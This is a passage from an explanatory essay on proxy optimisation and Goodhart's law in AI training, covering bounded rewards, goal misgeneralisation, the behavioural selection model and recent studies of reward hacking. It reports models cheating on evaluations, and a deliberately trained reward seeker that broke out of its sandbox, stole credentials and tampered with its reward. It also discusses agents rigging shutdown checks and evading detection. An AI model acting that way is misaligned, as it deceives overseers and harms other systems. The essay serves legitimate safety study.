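But the finite target helps only if the agent leaves the remaining resources alone. If it uses the other 40 to recount and guard its 60 units of *x*, the result is worse than if it had maximised *x*. An agent prone to over-verification would do this, because the proxy gives it no reason to care about *y*.

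In this example, the loss from maximising *x* can never exceed 4.14, because *y* can't fall below zero and value stays finite when *y* is zero. If value were the sum of the logarithms of *x* and *y*, the loss would have no limit, since the logarithm of *y* falls indefinitely as *y* approaches zero. Food is more like this second case, since Midas's gold couldn't make up for having nothing to eat. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one thing the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough to cause a loss of that size.

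They also simulated a website that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy included only two of these. Whichever two it included, the total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting level. Early gains were therefore poor evidence that it was safe to keep optimizing the proxy.

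One proposed remedy is for the robot to keep everything outside the proxy unchanged. Suppose *x* starts at 30 and *y* at 40, with 30 units of resources unused. A robot that can't change *y* will use up those resources raising *x* to 60, which takes the value from 11.80 to 14.07. Every increase in the proxy also increases the true value, so the robot doesn't need a finite target. However, it has to identify which things to leave alone, and there may be a great many.

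Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. If *x* is 10 and *y* is 90, a little more *x* is worth three times as much as the same amount of *y*, so people should tell the robot to increase *x*, then give it a different proxy before *x* passes 50. This works in the model if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, doesn't stop them from intervening, and doesn't waste resources. A robot that did waste resources could destroy most of *y* for a tiny gain in *x* before anyone reacted, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

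A proxy can also go wrong by including something that people want only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an instrumental goal to reach a terminal goal, then returns to an ordinary state for a long time. Suppose that reaching the terminal goal is worth 100 and the whole cycle takes 1,000 days, so the agent averages 0.1 a day. If the proxy also gives 0.2 a day for remaining at the instrumental goal, the agent will stay there forever and never reach the terminal goal its designers wanted. Like Aristotle's miser, it treats the means as an end, even though the reward for reaching the terminal goal is 500 times the daily reward for staying at the instrumental one.

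### Errors with heavy tails

So far the proxy has omitted or added something definite. The reward models that developers use to train language models on human judgements have less predictable errors. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, in the hope that the reward model is reliable for familiar answers. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the KL divergence

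$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where *Q* gives the old probability of each answer and *P* the new one. If the two are the same, the divergence is zero.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show that this penalty may not be enough. They write the proxy score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error. Whether the penalty is enough depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

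For example, suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. If the model learns to produce such answers 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead learns to produce answers with errors above a million, it needs only one in 100,000 to get at least the same gain, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The model's average score can therefore rise by any amount while its behaviour hardly changes. Almost all its answers, and therefore their real value, stay the same.

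Now suppose the chance of an error above *t* is *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, which is light-tailed. Raising the average by 10 requires a divergence of about 10 in both cases, because extreme errors are so rare that the model has to change a lot to produce them even occasionally. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises the expected true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

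It is a strong assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of the quality of the answers. In a case like one in the paper, the model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large errors on ordinary ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary answers that the model overrates. However hard the system selects for a high score, the answers don't get much better than ordinary, even though the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero.

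Accepting any answer that scores above a threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues also consider this rule, which they note could describe a satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable actions. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value of the accepted answers back to the average for all answers.

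Suppose one answer in 100 is excellent and worth 10, and the others are worth nothing. The reward model overrates every answer, and the chance that it does so by more than *t* is 1/*t*³ for any *t* of at least 1. If answers must score above 10 to pass, about 91% of those that pass are excellent. If they must score above 100, an excellent answer passes only with an error above 90, almost as large as the error above 100 that a worthless one needs, and only about 1.4% of those that pass are excellent. So a finite target may work well if it is set at a level good answers actually reach, and be almost useless if it is much higher.

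### What a cap on the proxy changes

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. If every score above 10 counts as 10, an answer that the reward model overrates by a million earns the agent no more than an excellent one. Producing such an answer once in 100,000 times adds at most 0.0001 to the average reward, so the agent gains almost nothing from searching for larger errors.

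The cap doesn't help the agent tell good answers from bad ones among those that reach it. In the example, 9% of these answers are worthless, and the agent is indifferent between them and the excellent ones. If its training still penalises changes in behaviour, the best it can do is make all the answers at the cap more likely by the same factor, much as a quantilizer would, and about 91% of them will be excellent. Without the penalty, it could get a perfect proxy score by finding one worthless answer that reaches the cap and giving it every time.

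Where developers put the cap also matters. If they cap the *average* score instead of the score of each answer, the agent can reach the cap with one enormous error in 100,000 answers and leave everything else unchanged. Kwa and colleagues point out that a penalty on changes in behaviour would then make things worse, because such an error gets nearly all the reward with the smallest change in behaviour.

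A cap can be a mistake if the true value has a heavy tail. A program that trades shares should take rare, enormous gains and losses into account, but if its reward has limits, it has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A cap is more suitable for a firm that wants only a year's supply of paperclips.

### What happens in training

The best-known measurements of this problem come from a 2023 study of reward models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. In their synthetic experiments, a "gold" reward stood in for what people wanted. As a language model was optimised against a separate reward model and moved further from its starting point, its gold reward eventually began to fall. These overoptimisation curves became the standard picture of Goodhart's law in RLHF.

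Heavy tails may not have caused the decline in the earlier study. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests and were ambiguous in one. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. Using the best string they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline came from errors that weren't independent of true value. Their search can't rule out rare, extreme errors, though, and both models were small by current standards.

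Bounding the reward seems to help in practice. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on roughly 33,000 examples. Their proxy, a reward model, agreed with the recorded preferences only about 70% of the time. They first tried fixed ceilings on its score, and a lower ceiling reduced the proxy score but improved the answers. A stronger penalty on changes in the trained model's behaviour had a similar effect.

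Their own method compares each answer's score *r* with the score of a reference answer and uses

$$r_{RL} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r - r_{ref})}}$$

as the reward. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 3 points higher gets about 0.95, and one that scores 10 points higher gets 0.99995. Like the paperclip goal with a ceiling, this reward is bounded but impossible to complete. It is also the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the answer to the reference.

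Fu and colleagues then used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the trained models' answers with those of the model they started from, correcting for length. A score of 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0% |
| A function with a ceiling but no floor | 47.6% |
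| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| The bounded reward above | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score made the model much worse, although its proxy score kept rising. The clipped reward did no better, even though it is bounded at any given moment. This may be because the limits rise with the average score, so training can keep pushing the score up. Both models also wrote much longer answers, about 2,000 units with the raw score and 3,100 with clipping, up from about 900 at the start.

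In a second set of experiments with different data, training on the raw score eventually collapsed on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while training on the bounded reward did not. On Qwen3-4B-Base, both kinds of reward worked. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons from the Gemma2-2B runs and preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the automated judge's 68.5%. This is useful support, although they weren't independent raters.

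Fu and colleagues say that their method has only a limited effect on the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so developers can stop training a little late without ruining it. They also think that much of the benefit comes from more stable learning. The critic, a separate part of the system that predicts future rewards, predicts badly when rewards are very large, and the benefit was smaller with a training method that has no critic. These results are therefore good evidence for using bounded rewards, but they are only weak evidence that the trained model ends up with a bounded goal.

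### A limit on optimisation

If pursuing a proxy helps at first and later does harm, developers could stop before the harm begins. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that they need a principled limit of this kind for general-purpose AI.

1. Training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because models, data and computing power are all limited.
2. The objective itself never captures everything the developers want.
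3. Strong optimisation can turn such gaps into serious failures, depending on how the errors are distributed.
4. Developers can't write down their true goal precisely, so they can't tell in advance how the errors are distributed or when optimisation will become harmful.
5. A capable agent with the wrong goal may resist correction, so the harm could be irreversible.
6. Developers should therefore limit optimisation before they reach that point.

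The third step relies on mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka for particular families of distributions. If the true goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between goal and proxy, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the discrepancy's tail grows heavier compared with the goal's, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* treats the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because people's preferences are complicated and the proxy leaves much out.

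This default is the most doubtful part of the argument. Having many ways to go wrong doesn't show that very large errors are common, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. But if the failure would be permanent, even a modest chance of it would be a reason for caution.

Choosing the limit is harder. *Take Goodhart Seriously* suggests stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size or complexity of the model. But nobody can know how large the margin has to be without knowing where the breaking point is. In the example with *x* and *y*, a wide range of stopping points was nearly as good as the best one, but we could tell only because we knew how value depended on both. Fu and colleagues could see their models getting worse because they had a second judge that the training didn't use. Developers can use this kind of check whenever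 failure is gradual and visible. It won't work if the system behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, or if the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Checking a plan and shutting down

Another proposal, from an online forum, applies the idea of a second judge to an agent's plans. Machine learning researchers often hold back some of their data to test whether a model has learned something general. Designers could similarly describe a goal in more detail than they need to, give the agent only part of the description, and use the rest to check its plan. They might ask for hot coffee on the desk in five minutes, but hold back the requirements that the plan make little noise and leave the kitchen much as it was. If the plan meets these requirements even though the agent never saw them, it probably isn't exploiting a mistake in the description. If it doesn't, the agent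 should shut down.

Checking a plan against held-back requirements seems better suited to goals that can be completed than to unlimited ones. People know what a house with one more cup of coffee in it looks like, but they have little idea what a world with as much coffee as possible should look like, so the requirements would be hard to write. Also, if the designers keep adjusting the goal until the plan passes, the held-back requirements are no longer an independent test.

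The author concedes the more serious weakness that a planner that knows about the check will treat it as an obstacle. It might make a quiet plan that exploits a different mistake, or interfere with the test. As a remedy, the author suggests giving the agent a conditional goal: make coffee if the description of the goal is correct, and otherwise shut down. To find out whether the description is correct, the agent would work out what plan it would make if it didn't know about the check, then test that plan. It would have to regard the answer as a fact to discover, like a fact about the past, rather than something it could change. The author admits that building this kind of belief into an advanced AI could be very difficult.

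One critic argued that an agent with ordinary preferences would still have a reason to influence the test. Suppose making coffee is worth 1 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0. It would then prefer to pass and might cheat if it could. The author suggests making shutdown worth more than coffee, so that an agent that can rig the test will make itself fail. This is safer, but if the test is easy to rig, the agent will shut down instead of making coffee.

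## What goals trained AI systems acquire

Capping an agent's reward, or rewarding shutdown more than cheating, makes the agent safer only if training gives it the corresponding preferences. Even an error-free reward doesn't guarantee this, because training rewards behaviour, and different goals may produce the same behaviour in every training situation. A system could therefore learn an open-ended goal from a reward for something finite, or a goal confined to one task from an unlimited reward.

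### The coin and the end of the level

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned a reward of 10 and nothing else earned any, so the reward was exactly what the researchers intended. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

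The share of coins an agent collects can be a misleading guide to its goal. In a later run of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. But the trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it. It may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

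Langosco and colleagues also gave some levels an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time. This is a little surprising, because the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different proxies. Rewarding the agent for a finite goal, getting the coin, had also produced behaviour with no stopping point.

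Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

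Sometimes training doesn't determine which goal the agent should learn. One agent, trained to reach a yellow line, was then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the designers wanted it to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal, but nothing in its training distinguished a preference for lines from a preference for yellow things.

This kind of failure requires training varied enough for the system to become skilful, and a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are common, so whether the failure occurs depends largely on which goal is easier to learn. The proxy has an advantage if it is simpler than the intended goal or if the system encounters it more often.

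### When a means becomes an end

In another of their games, an agent explores a maze that contains keys and chests. It is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so an extra key was nearly always useful. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In a maze with five chests and ten keys, a sixth key doesn't help an agent whose only goal is to open chests. But their agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed its reward.

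The number of chests limits how many keys the agent needs, but it behaved as though it wanted as many as possible. It treated a means with a natural limit as something like an unbounded final goal. This is the miser's mistake again, although the agent may not have valued keys in any rich sense. It sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. That looks more like a habit of moving towards key-shaped things than a considered final goal.

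Langosco and colleagues compare such proxies to the results of human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave many descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Caring about proxies may even be the better way to leave descendants. They note that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if they train on a proxy for it. For example, an animal that eats when it is hungry will probably leave more descendants than one that has to work out how each meal would affect its number of grandchildren.

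The comparison with evolution shows that a selection process can produce agents that don't want what it selects for, but it is much less useful for predicting which goals an AI will have. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that developers first train current models on a vast amount of human writing, which requires them to understand concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early. Evolution had no such stage. A model could understand honesty without caring about it, but having the concept early makes later training more likely to build on it.

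Evolution also gives no reason to expect that learned goals will be finite or unbounded. Hunger, which Redwood Research compared to an AI's cheaply satisfied preferences, stops influencing people once they have eaten. The desire for status, which presumably also evolved, seems to have no such stopping point.

### What reward does during training

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner argues that an agent trained with rewards doesn't necessarily want reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, it would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward. Turner thinks deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that primarily value reward in this way.

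His argument concerns methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without giving it a model of the world to plan with. In the simplest of these methods, each update to the agent is roughly

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where *θ* stands for the numbers inside the network, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward that followed. The update makes rewarded actions more likely, and a reward of 10 has ten times the effect of a reward of 1. The agent need not observe *R* or have any concept of it. Reward strengthens whatever led to the action, which in CoinRun was apparently a tendency to go right.

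One objection to Turner's argument is that a simple training rule can produce a complicated agent. If a network gets better results by predicting what will earn reward and then planning to get it, the same updates can strengthen that procedure. The argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that agents want reward, but it is less convincing as proof that they won't. It also leaves open whether their goals will be finite, since an agent could learn a goal it can complete, such as eating one pizza, or one it can't, such as going right.

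### Motives that look the same in training

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more general account, the behavioural selection model. It treats an AI as containing "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside the AI drives its choices. A pattern that makes the AI act in ways that training reinforces is more likely to survive and influence its behaviour after release. Predicting an AI's motives therefore involves working out which patterns would contribute most to their own selection.

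*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three prominent answers. *Fitness-seekers* want influence after release for its own sake, or want a close cause of it, such as reward. *Schemers* want influence because it would help them achieve some long-term goal, which could be almost anything. *Kludges* have a collection of separate motives that happened to work in training, such as passing tests and agreeing with the user.

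These answers differ in how far the AI's concerns extend, although "fitness-seeker" covers two rather different cases.

| Type of motive | What the AI wants for its own sake | How far it extends |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker, for reward | A high score on the current task | One task |
| Fitness-seeker, for influence | Having influence after release | As long as the AI is in use |
| Schemer | An almost arbitrary long-term goal | No fixed limit |
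| Kludge | Several proxies that worked in training | Mostly familiar situations |

A wish for a high score on one task is scope-limited, but it isn't necessarily completable. An AI that wants to pass every test in a set can finish, but if it wants a program to run as fast as possible, there may always be a slightly faster version. Limiting a goal's scope to one task also doesn't restrict what the AI does during that task, so even the narrowest of these goals could lead to a lot of harm.

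If each of these motives leads to the behaviour that training reinforces most, they all look the same during training. For example, all of them would make a model cheat whenever cheating earned more reward. They lead to different behaviour later. A schemer might try to disable oversight once it had the chance, while a kludge would be unlikely to carry out such an unfamiliar plan competently.

This is useful for working out what to test, but it limits what the model can predict. If selection favours several motives equally, another factor, such as which is easiest to learn, must determine which one the AI acquires. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out the effect of an AI reflecting on its motives, which might be the main influence on them. It adds that culture explains a great deal of human motivation, and that AI systems may develop something similar once they have better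 memory and can communicate better with each other.

### Cheating in 2025 and 2026

Recent language models cheat often enough to make some tests of their abilities hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. METR defined cheating as any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic software.

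Counting the cheating as failure gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust, and it noted that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

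Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, reports results that METR published in 2025. One model's rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions and the same with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate rose to 95% when the instructions asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. When they said that the work would help Alzheimer's research, it was still 70%.

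Models from more than one developer behave this way. In June 2026 the software company Cursor used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. That model classified 63% of the successful solutions as known answers that Claude had looked up instead of working out. The studies that Rogero surveys disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often, but the methods of cheating have become more elaborate.

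The most serious case he describes is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to cheat on the tests they had been given. If so, they did a great deal of damage without needing a plan for the distant future, because they were very determined to achieve the quite limited goal of scoring well on a task.

Cheating alone doesn't show that a model wants a high score for its own sake. In one benchmark Rogero mentions, 72% of the reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which suggested that models often regard an exploit as a legitimate solution. A model could also have learned a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without thinking about reward. A defender of Turner's view can add that looking up an answer produces an unintended solution, which is different from valuing the reward signal.

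### Whether cheating changes what a model wants

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that language models which learned to hack the rewards in the company's own training environments for coding went on to behave badly in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes this result. Although the environments were real, the researchers also trained the models on specially written documents. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious actors and engaged in sabotage.

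Rogero reports that training the models on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the hacking. A less obvious remedy was to tell the models during training that hacking was acceptable, so that they were still following instructions when they hacked. Researchers don't understand well why this works. One possibility is that models learn something about what kind of assistant they are from the behaviour that is rewarded, and that an assistant that cheats against instructions is a worse kind than one that has permission.

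Later results are more mixed and show that learning to cheat doesn't always change a model's behaviour very widely. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the finding with openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They got the models to hack their rewards consistently, but found only some of the wider misbehaviour. As its title indicates, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports hacking without the most serious effects when reinforcement learning was the only training method.

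The most direct test of how far such goals extend comes from Anthropic. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., August 2026) describes a large model deliberately trained on 80 real environments with known weaknesses. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

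The system's written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score or the grader's approval. In evaluations with no clear grader, or no chance to earn a high reward by misbehaving, it appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. They concluded that it appeared to want reward within the task, the narrowest goal listed in the behavioural selection model.

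This fits the evidence well, but the researchers chose hackable environments for the study, so the result indicates what might happen if a developer neglected the problem, not what usually happens. They also found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that the model was misaligned. If tests can miss a strong desire for reward, they could also miss a longer-term goal, especially one that gave the model a reason to behave well for now.

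### Sensitivity to the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reward-seeking without relying on what a model writes about its reasons. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact style of Python code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy uses the compact style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. A model that sides with the leadership has a negative gap.

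The researchers applied this method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. The gaps between other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, stayed comparatively flat and close to zero, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

They also tested honesty, which matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. A model like this might keep its promises in a test only because it thought the test rewarded honesty.

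To check the method, the researchers tested it on a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. The model's average gap for one coding feature was 86 points, versus 33 for the same model without that training. This supports the measurement but can't show whether the grader's approval is a final goal. A reward-seeker, as they define it, might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. The goal of approval could end with the task, while the other goal might have no limit.

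### Holding two quantities steady

The evidence so far concerns what models learn from rewards in training. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested a simpler question, whether a model will pursue a finite goal stated in plain words, on two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The idea came from biology, where an animal tries to keep its body temperature within a range and gains nothing from making it as high as possible.

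In the simplest version, the model had to keep one quantity close to a target. At each step it chose how much to add, and the quantity also rose or fell at random. The model got a point for each unit it added, but if the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of the gap. Each model completed 10 trials of 100 steps. Both models rarely failed.

The models began to fail when they had to manage two quantities at once, even though the two didn't affect each other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini managed both well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second, which ended 227 units above its target of 100. In another, it added 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and so on, with a few interruptions, and finished 10,978 above the target. By then it was gaining about 300 points a step for adding units and losing more than 100,000 for overshooting, so it wasn't exploiting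 the reward.

In a third task, models could divide up to 10 units between two totals at each step, and each added unit was worth less as its total grew. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first split the units fairly evenly, but from the eleventh step on it gave all 10 to the first total. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154, so another unit would have been worth about seven times as much in the second as in the first. An explicit hint to balance the totals improved the results but didn't prevent all the failures.

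Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the models behaved like runaway maximisers. They suggest several possible explanations, including a default assumption that more is better and a tendency for models to copy their own earlier actions. The second explanation fits the sequence of 15, 20, 25 and 30 particularly well, because language models first learn to continue patterns. If that is the cause, the model may have lost track of the goal it was given without acquiring a goal of maximising anything, though the results looked much like maximising.

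The experiments don't show how common the problem is, because the paper presents selected trials and gives no overall failure rates. Some trials went well from beginning to end. Much more capable models have appeared since, and the researchers leave open how models trained to reason at length would do. But the results count against assuming that a model will keep to a finite goal just because it understands the goal and can pursue it for a while.

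### Whether language models have settled goals

A language model may have no final goal of its own. A model trained on human writing can play many roles, depending on the context. It will haggle over prices if someone asks it to play a greedy merchant, and express concern for the patient if asked to play a nurse. On this view, a goal belongs to the role, so it may last no longer than the conversation.

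Much of the evidence fits this picture. Anthropic's reward-seeking model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader. METR thinks cheating rates depend partly on prompts. The models in the *BioBlue* experiments could hold one quantity steady but not two. Even the CoinRun agent, which is far simpler than a language model, had one part that favoured moving right and another that favoured the wall.

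A system with one goal can still behave differently in different contexts. A student who cares only about marks may work hard in exams and be lazy and generous everywhere else. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader while keeping the task the same. The model's sensitivity to the grader showed up in both its coding style and its honesty, and it grew over training. That suggests a disposition that carries over between tasks, even if it falls well short of a final goal that governs everything the model does.

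Dispositions learned in one role can also spread to others. Rogero describes how OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality for its models with a reward that happened to favour mentions of goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT developed a strange preference for goblins, though this is hardly a final goal.

Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal way to decide whether a system has a goal. They compare how probable its behaviour would be if it were pursuing some reward and if it were following an unoptimised rule. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a system heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for a system that got stuck when its starting position changed. But the method needs a list of possible goals and their initial probabilities, and the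 calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments and is impossible for a current language model.

More behavioural testing may not settle the matter. *From personas to intentions* argues that most methods for describing a model's persona don't look for evidence that could distinguish between competing motives. A model may pass the tests and still have harmful aims if training improves its results without changing its motives. A test is useful only if the competing motives predict different behaviour in it. For a long-term goal, such a test might offer the model a convincing opportunity to gain power.

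It would also help to know whether a model realises it is being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another group that tests AI systems, found GPT-5.6 Sol much less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that it was in a test. It may have noticed less often, or noticed without mentioning it. METR saw the open cheating as somewhat reassuring, because developers who could detect it would probably detect worse behaviour too. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

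The objection may also weaken over time. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that current models tend to become unreliable in very long contexts, where their errors often accumulate instead of being corrected. This would make it hard for a model to keep any goal for long. A model that could remember its earlier work, communicate well with other copies of itself and influence its own training might settle on goals that its developers had not tested for.
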